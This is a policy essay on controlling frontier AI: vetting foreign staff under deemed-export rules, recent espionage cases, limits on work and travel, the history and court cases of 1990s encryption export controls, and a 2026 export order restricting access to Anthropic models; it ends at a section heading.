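American companies already screen some staff to comply with the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa opens a controlled chip design in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a licence first. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, so it would stop covering the engineer once she received a green card.

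The rule is hard to apply to AI models because a model, unlike a blueprint that a company can lock up, can generate controlled information whenever someone asks for it. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel give the example of testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical or biological weapon. If it can, whoever runs the test may receive controlled information, even if the model itself is not controlled. They would therefore have companies record employees' prompts and the models' replies.

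Defence contractors and chip makers handle deemed exports with technology control plans, written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel think every frontier developer whose foreign staff might see controlled technology should have one. They would screen employees more strictly when their access is more dangerous.

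| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Question unreleased models, or run biological, chemical or cyber tests | Also regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there, and business or financial ties |
| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Also foreign influence, foreign loyalties and money troubles, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

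The second row comes from the US rules on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from seeing technical data. The third adapts the government's guidelines for security clearances. The scheme is attractive because most employees would not be vetted. If 50 of a company's 4,000 employees can move the weights, only those 50 have to answer questions about their debts.

Nationality still matters in the hardest cases. Citizens of some partner countries can see certain controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, so the company must apply for a licence for each one and keep that person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. The government's policy under the arms rules is to refuse these applications. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies would probably have to exclude Chinese citizens from some weapons-related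 tests, though not from advanced models in general.

The federal government has offered to help AI companies vet their staff. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the agencies 120 days and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as a possible part of a partnership. The memorandum has nothing more on vetting AI companies' staff, so it doesn't require companies to vet anyone or set a standard for doing so. A week later the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to shut its own foreign staff out of its newest models. That restriction applied no matter how thoroughly a company vetted its employees.

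The government's help would be useful because it holds intelligence that no company has. Its help might also get around a legal obstacle in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, obtain written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs.

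Either change would remove a justified protection. Background reports contain mistakes, and a candidate who never sees the report can't point out that it describes someone else with the same name. People who are refused a federal security clearance generally receive written reasons and can appeal. Someone who loses a job at an AI company because of the government's secret advice should get at least the same, although an official might have to summarise the evidence to avoid exposing an informant.

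### The espionage cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing documents three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

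A check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing. Continuous vetting would have had a better chance, since it looks for new business ties abroad. But Ding took documents about Google's data-centre hardware and software, and a company that reserved its strictest checks for people who can move model weights might not have included him. Apart from the foreign ties, the case is ordinary theft of trade secrets, which an American employee could just as well commit for an American rival.

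The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan has not yet gone to trial. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there and that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

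Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations. His lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, while prosecutors say the investigation is not over, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The judge released him on $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

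If the allegations are true, a review of his foreign contacts might have raised a warning. But simpler measures also worked. OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it, and its cameras had recorded Alfozan near a room where he had no authority to attend meetings. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Khawam and Schnabel recommend keeping records of questions to models, which could alert a security team to searches like that, whatever the employee's nationality.

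AI companies are already spending heavily on counterintelligence without a law requiring it. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 9 people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI went from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies monitor its own staff. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs, and a rule based on nationality is of little use against applicants with forged passports.

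Vetting should cover senior managers as well as technical staff. Executives can have broad access to company secrets, and a foreign intelligence service could use a personal relationship to obtain them. A scheme limited to technical staff would miss this risk.

### Limits on work and travel

Vetting protects files and facilities, but an engineer who leaves a frontier developer also takes her knowledge with her, including which training methods failed. That knowledge is very valuable to a competitor, and no log shows that she took it. California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a rival, so only a government can do much to stop her from taking what she knows abroad. This is the best argument for limiting where such engineers may work.

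In October 2022 the US Commerce Department applied licensing to individuals in the chip industry, barring "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country) from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips without a licence. The Dutch machine maker ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom now had to consider whether their jobs were legal.

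The effect on China's chips is much harder to measure, because the department restricted sales of chip-making machines at the same time. The two measures together did not stop SMIC, China's largest chip maker, from producing the advanced processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023. Some people gave up their American citizenship to keep their jobs, including Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. In October 2023 the department exempted many Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, which suggests that the first version was broader than necessary.

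Congress has considered a similar power for AI. The ENFORCE Act would let the Commerce Department control what Americans do as well as what they export. For example, it could require American laboratories to carry out security checks before working with Chinese laboratories linked to the military, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. Such a limit on particular partnerships would be much easier to justify than a ban on taking a job.

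China appears to have gone further. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that America might detain them as leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Nobody outside China can say how many people these limits affect or whether they have protected any secrets. One drawback is that researchers who expect to lose their passports have a reason to leave the country before they become important enough to be restricted.

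An equivalent American travel ban would face serious legal objections. A licence applies to work that someone has chosen, and vetting applies to access that an employer controls, but a travel ban would restrict a person who may have done nothing wrong. The law already punishes employees who take trade secrets to a new employer, and a government that wants more protection could pay a few key people to wait a year before changing jobs.

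### The cost in talent

Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Khawam and Schnabel cite this estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Kraus (2025) adds in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that six of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were immigrants.

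A rule on foreign staff would affect somewhat fewer than 70 per cent of the country's best researchers, because that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But even if the rule applied to only half of that 70 per cent, it would cover about a third of the best researchers. If there were 1,000 leading researchers, and one in ten of the 350 covered by the rule left as a result, the country would lose 35 of them, some to the competitors that the rule was supposed to hold back. China recruits foreign scientists through state programmes and has created a new visa for young ones, and Britain has set up a £54 million fund for the same purpose.

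Some evidence suggests that suspicion drives people away. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, investigated many academics of Chinese descent, and several of the best-known cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to reply, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. Still, many of the scientists who felt unsafe had not been accused of anything.

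Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but he would rather deal with this through better computer security and vetting. He also argues that China is so close behind that it has little left to gain by copying. That argument is weaker than the rest, since stolen weights would let a rival close even a lead of a few months. Undetected thefts are also hard to count, so the few prosecutions are a poor guide to how much damage foreign or American insiders do.

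Companies can also break the law by screening too eagerly. American employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, and export rules allow only limited exceptions. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A company that fears export penalties may stop interviewing Chinese applicants, which is illegal but hard for any one applicant to prove. Khawam and Schnabel's scheme reduces this temptation by basing most checks on what employees can access and what they do. It would work even better if companies also applied the strictest tier to Americans, because an American who can move the weights could do the same harm.

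### Research by AI agents

Personnel rules are based on the assumption that people do the work. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at frontier developers implies that they now use AI agents for part of it. An agent has no nationality, relatives or bank account to investigate, and it can't appear before a licensing board or lose a career. Yet it may have access to the same code as the engineer who started it. OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge collection, whose size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, according to people who spoke to AsiaOne, but an agent can now search all of it.

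A law could make a licensed engineer responsible for whatever her agents do, much as one engineer signs for a bridge that hundreds of people designed. This would give the victim or the regulator someone to blame, but a person who supervises dozens of agents can read only a small part of what they write. Vetting her also would not detect a flaw in the model. Developers can instead limit which files an agent may open, record every action it takes and require two people to approve any transfer of weights. These controls would also stop some human thieves, and a regulator would have to impose them on the company.

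## Can a technique be contained once it is known? Encryption export controls

Background checks and locked files can protect a secret that few people hold. In the 1990s the United States took on the harder task of slowing the spread of strong encryption, a technique that anyone could read about in a library. Strong encryption scrambles a message so thoroughly that only someone with the right key can read it.

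Until the 1970s the NSA held most American knowledge of cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then university researchers began to publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman explained how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. A year later the government adopted a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), to protect unclassified messages. Programmers anywhere could write encryption software from published descriptions. The government couldn't take back that knowledge, so it used export law to restrict exports of encryption products.

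The main reason for the controls was that the NSA needed to read foreign messages. The police had a similar worry. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* reports that Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told senators that unbreakable encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". It also notes that encryption had turned up in the case of the spy Aldrich Ames. But intelligence officials did not expect to hold the technique back for ever. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to make companies show their products to the government before selling them abroad. It is therefore fairer to judge the controls by how long they delayed that spread, and what harm they did, than by whether they stopped it altogether.

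### From munition to ordinary export

Until 1996 the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. It had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse one on very general grounds, and no judge could review the decision. Software companies preferred the Commerce Department, which licenses ordinary goods with military uses, because it had to decide within 120 days and give specific reasons, and exporters could challenge its decisions in court. The State Department gradually transferred some products to Commerce, including those that only checked passwords or detected tampering.

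At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved nearly all non-military encryption to Commerce's export controls but withheld one of the main advantages of the move, which was that Commerce normally had to consider whether foreigners could already get an equivalent product elsewhere. Clinton's order exempted encryption from that test and declared that exporting it could harm national security even if equivalents were available abroad, as the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a court brief, explains. The government could therefore keep blocking exports of a product when foreigners already had an equivalent one.

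The controls mostly ended on 14 January 2000. Under the new rules, described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), a company could send a product to the Commerce Department for technical review and start exporting it 30 days later. It could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer outside the embargoed countries, and ordinary retail products to foreign governments too. The government kept its licensing power mainly for sales of more specialised products to foreign governments and armed forces. It had largely stopped regulating how strong a product was and concentrated on who was buying it. In the 2000 fiscal year the bureau approved 842 of 1,094 licence applications, refused nine and returned the rest without a decision.

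### Forty bits

For most of the 1990s, the government used key length to decide which encryption products could be exported. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If a cipher has no flaw to exploit, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message makes sense, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A limit on key length therefore separates products by how well they resist attack, which makes it a capability threshold.

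In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed that mass-market software using either of two named ciphers could come off the munitions list if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. To check a product, the State Department supplied test data and a key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and officials compared the result with the right answer. This test was much clearer than any that exists for a frontier model. But the detailed conditions appeared only in a State Department newsletter, so officials could change them without inviting public comment.

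The threshold also had exceptions for trusted customers. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could generally get stronger encryption for their internal messages. A bank in Frankfurt might receive a licence for a product that a newspaper in the same city could not easily buy.

From the beginning of 1997, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that keeps a spare key that the government can obtain with legal authority. In December 1998, the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to stop controlling products of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits for mass-market products.

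The difference between 40 and 56 bits is far larger than it looks.

2^40 = about 1.1 trillion keys

2^56 = about 72 quadrillion keys, or 65,536 times as many

Suppose an attacker has a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second, about as fast as one that an American nonprofit built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
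| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

On average the attacker would find the key after trying half the possibilities, so a message encrypted with a 56-bit key would stay secret for between four and five days, and one encrypted with a 128-bit key would stay secret for longer than the sun will last. For a company, 128-bit encryption was almost as fast and cheap as weaker encryption, so customers resented having to buy the 40-bit version.

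### The code-breaking contests

Officials said the ciphers they allowed for export were good enough for ordinary customers. Researchers responded by breaking them in public. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of the Netscape web browser. It took him eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 machines to break another message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. He did so in one of a series of contests run by RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption and wanted looser export rules.

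| Date of solution | What broke the 56-bit DES message | Time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Volunteers' computers, linked over the internet | About three months |
| February 1998 | A larger network of volunteers' computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | The same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers | 22 hours 15 minutes |

The volunteer networks were impressive but worried few officials. According to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, the teams had up to 22,000 members and more than 50,000 processors. A criminal could hardly assemble a network that large in secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, therefore built a machine with custom chips in under a year, for less than $250,000. EFF put its speed at 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives more than 92 billion. The machine found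 the key in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky, because at 88 billion keys a second it had tried only a quarter of the possibilities. The decoded message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". Six months later the machine and the volunteers worked together, and EFF (1999) reported that the combined system was testing 245 billion keys a second when it found the key.

EFF published the machine's complete design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules.

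The contests showed that a fixed threshold had become stricter without any official changing it, though they did not show that anyone was robbing banks this way. As computers improved, a 40-bit product protected its owner less every year, so the burden of obeying the rule grew. Compute thresholds for AI have nearly the opposite problem, because better training methods let developers build stronger models while staying below the threshold.

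### The book and the disk

The government ended most of the encryption export controls itself, and no court ruling against them had lasting effect, although people often say that the courts struck them down because code is speech. Some courts did recognise software as a means of conveying ideas, as EFF recalled in 2026 when it compared the new export controls on Anthropic's models with the old ones on encryption.

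The oddest of the three main cases involved a book, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code (the human-readable text of a program) for several strong ciphers. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export the book, and the department replied within three weeks that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. In May the department classed the disk as a munition, and 13 months later it rejected his final appeal (U.S. Department of State, 1995).

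The government had a serious argument for treating the disk differently from the book. A computer can turn source code on a disk into a working program within seconds, whereas someone with the book has to type in the code and correct the mistakes. That work would have delayed a careless person but would hardly have stopped a foreign intelligence service, which could hire someone to do it. Phil Karn also said that the disk's contents had been on an Italian server since September 1994.

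Karn sued and lost. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of March 1996, Judge Charles Richey called the case a classic example of litigants needlessly involving the courts in the president's policy decisions. Karn appealed, but eleven days before the hearing the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding the constitutional question. Commerce again classed the disk as a controlled item. After the January 2000 reform, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes", although winning in court would have been more satisfying.

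### Bernstein's vanishing victory

Daniel Bernstein came much closer to winning. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had invented a cipher called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper and two short programs. He later added instructions in plain English. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish his work, and it told him he needed a licence for both the paper and the code. It dropped the requirement for the paper only in June 1995, four months after he sued.

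Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in Bernstein's favour three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, and in December she found the State Department's rules unconstitutional, just as Commerce was taking over. In August 1997 she found Commerce's rules unconstitutional too and ordered the department not to enforce them against him or other users of his program. She suspended that order two weeks later so that the government could appeal.

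On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, explained that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts are deeply suspicious of such rules. Fletcher objected to the way this licensing system worked, but did not rule out all restrictions on code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or to refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

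The ruling was broad because the panel had refused to separate the rules on source code from those on other encryption products. The U.S. Department of Justice made this point in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), when the government asked a larger group of judges to rehear the case. On 30 September, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, granted the rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion. The ruling had never taken effect, and now nobody could cite it as binding law. EFF, which had supported Bernstein, acknowledged the withdrawal in a notice at the time.

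The larger group of judges never heard the case. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of them and said that researchers need not email officials whenever they changed an algorithm. In a brief that year, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Justice Department had complained that Bernstein kept citing "an appellate decision that no longer exists". In 2003 Patel relied on the government's promises to rule that Bernstein had no standing to sue, because he faced no threat of enforcement. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but the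 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records a judgment for the government.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to put some encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy containing the controlled code would need one. A trial judge held that encryption code was too functional to count as protected speech.

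In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court therefore held that the First Amendment protects source code, and this holding, unlike the Ninth Circuit's, stood.

But Martin used a more lenient test than Fletcher had. Under his test, the government may restrict code because of what it does, provided the harm is real and the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". He added that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the evidence so far did not settle whether it should. He sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed rules. The ruling established that the government has to justify controls on source code. Trial judges had upheld the encryption controls against both Karn and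 Junger, but no appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether the controls were constitutional.

### Why the government gave way

The law professor Michael Froomkin argued in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) that the government deliberately relaxed the rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down, and promised not to prosecute people whom the remaining rules still covered. The timing fits, since the move to Commerce came days before Karn's appeal and the reform of 2000 came before the rehearing in Bernstein. But the government faced other pressures too. Software companies were lobbying hard, and by 1999 committees in both houses of Congress had reported bills on encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. EFF's machine had also made the 56-bit limit difficult to defend.

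The cases were therefore more useful to the people who brought them than the final judgments suggest. They were also slow, taking six years for Karn and more than ten for Bernstein, counting from his first request. If an AI developer's challenge to an export rule took that long, the model would be several generations out of date by the time the developer won the right to sell it.

### The rules on people

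The controls applied to a product, but breaking them was a crime, so individual programmers carried much of the risk. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. A friend posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

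The investigation did nothing to retrieve PGP. It may well have frightened other programmers, but this is hard to measure because people rarely announce what they decide not to publish. In the Bernstein case, for example, Junger told the court that he had censored his own work, and other evidence showed that the State Department had found another programmer in violation for posting encryption software online.

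PGP's users also took advantage of the exemption for books. In 1997 its American publisher printed the source code of a new version and legally exported the books to Europe. Volunteers there spent weeks scanning more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

From the end of 1996, Americans also needed a licence to give foreigners technical assistance if they intended to help them make controlled encryption products abroad. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself prove that intention. The rule was meant to stop a company that was forbidden to export a program from sending an engineer to rewrite it overseas. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell strong encryption software made by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake, and the Commerce Department looked into whether Sun's engineers had helped to write it. The rule also caused difficulties for volunteers.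 *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (2000) was a guide for American programmers who wanted to know whether they could take part in open-source encryption projects.

A company could avoid the restriction by hiring people who already knew how to do the work. In 1999 RSA opened an Australian subsidiary with two local programmers who had written a widely used encryption library and needed no American help.

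The deemed-export rule covered encryption code, so it also affected foreigners in the United States. Junger worried that he might not be able to admit foreign students to his course, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The 2000 reform allowed American companies to share encryption technology with their foreign staff under a licence exception. By then, many universities and companies had spent years deciding what people could read based on their nationality.

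### Did the delay work?

In its report for 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration argued that controls on a small group of companies could be very effective, because those companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most countries able to make advanced products shared American security concerns. The bureau was evaluating its own work, and it admitted that software is hard to track once people can send it over the internet. It also found open-source encryption harder to control than commercial products.

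The best-known evidence on the other side is a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). Using the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, the survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

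Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. That calls for some caution, although the study lists the products and readers could check them. A more important limitation is that a listed product may have very few users. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. A foreign office that bought an American browser or email program usually got whatever encryption came with it.

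The controls probably helped the NSA most by keeping the default encryption in exported software weak. Most people, including plenty of criminals and government officials, use the default settings, so a large amount of ordinary traffic stayed readable for perhaps eight years, from the 40-bit agreement of 1992 until the reform of 2000. Anyone who wanted strong encryption could get PGP or buy a foreign product. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much useful information the NSA got from everyone else, so outsiders can't weigh the policy's main benefit against its drawbacks.

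The export controls helped Brokat, a small German company, win business from German banks, because it could offer stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues cite a government advisory committee which found in 1998 that Brokat, which had barely existed four years earlier, had half the European market for internet banking software. The Commerce and NSA study also found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security at all, since many didn't want to maintain a strong version for customers at home and a weak one for everybody else. If so, the controls left Americans less secure too.

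A National Research Council committee, led by a former deputy secretary of state, weighed these arguments in 1996. It concluded that encryption would inevitably become widespread and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It recommended allowing exports of DES at once and relaxing the remaining controls gradually, without abolishing them. The government took most of that advice about four years later.

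### The ciphers left behind

Weak encryption also outlived the law that had required it. Web servers in the 1990s had to work with both American and export browsers, so programmers built the weak "export" ciphers into the standard software for secure connections. The law changed in 2000, but many companies never removed the weak ciphers.

In March 2015 researchers in Europe and at Microsoft announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, the longest that the 1992 conditions had allowed for exchanging keys, and some browsers would accept it by mistake. Such a key is based on the product of two primes. The attacker could find the primes in several hours with about $100 of rented computing and then read the traffic. More than a quarter of secure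 web servers still accepted these keys, and so did browsers from Apple and Google.

Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on the method Diffie and Hellman invented. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. After about a week of preparatory calculation, an attacker could break a connection in a minute or two.

Programmers deserve some of the blame, since they had 15 years to delete the old ciphers. But without the export rules, they would have had no reason to write them. Most of the people exposed in 2015 were ordinary users, many of them American, whom the controls were never meant to affect.

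### How far the comparison goes

Encryption was unusually hard to contain. In 1995 a British student, Adam Back, wrote a strong cipher in a few lines of code, which protesters printed on T-shirts. By contrast, training the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would require about 10,600 A100 chips running at full speed for twelve weeks, and a government can at least try to withhold the chips.

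Copying the finished model is another matter. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the weights fill 400 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone with a connection of one gigabit a second could send them abroad in less than an hour. The recipient would need at least five large A100s just to hold the model in memory, but that is a far smaller obstacle than training it. Published weights are therefore about as hard to recall as PGP was. Nor would the rule about books be of any use, as the weights would cover some 400 million pages at 500 numbers a page. (Rozenshtein thinks this unreadability also gives weights a weaker claim than source code to be speech.)

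A closed model is easier to control than any encryption program was, because its developer can cut off a customer at any time, whereas Netscape could do nothing about a browser it had already sold. The history of encryption export controls is therefore weak evidence that controls on access to closed models would be ineffective.

The history of encryption export controls is a useful guide to regulating training methods, which are ideas, like the work of Diffie and Hellman, and spread through papers and the people who know them. DeepSeek needed only months to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method. Regulators who tried to keep such a method inside the United States would soon face the same questions about lectures, foreign students and engineers who help friends abroad, and the experience of the 1990s gives little reason to think they would succeed for long.

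Even a short delay can be worthwhile if somebody uses it. If software companies had a capable hacking model a few months before criminals did, they could repair the flaws it finds. The encryption controls gave the public no comparable benefit. They gave the NSA more time by keeping everyone else's protection weak, and banks, hospitals and private citizens would have been safer with stronger encryption. Controls on a model that can help someone design a pathogen would have a better balance of benefit and harm, because few people have a legitimate use for that ability.

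Any control of this kind needs a way to end. Clinton's order let officials keep restricting encryption exports without considering whether comparable products were already available abroad, and the policy changed only after several more years of lawsuits, lobbying and public code-breaking. For AI, Congress could require the Commerce Department to check every few months whether an equivalent of a restricted model was freely available abroad, and to lift the restriction if it was. Open-weight Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so many restrictions on American models would last no more than one or two reviews.

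## Who may use a model? The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The developer of a closed model can cut off its customers at any time, so a government can withdraw such a model worldwide with an order to one company. The US Commerce Department came close to doing that in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

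### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable and had approved its release.

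At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had sent these letters to chip makers before, but it had never used export law to control access to an AI model. In August 2022 it used a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and about six weeks later it published a rule for the whole industry.

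Lutnick wrote that until further notice Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The term "foreign person" covers companies incorporated abroad but, as under the deemed-export rule, not permanent residents. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices, but not to a Chinese citizen with a green card.

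Anthropic announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He left the ban on Fable in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos but not Fable, the version with more safeguards. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security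 risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### What was wrong with Fable?

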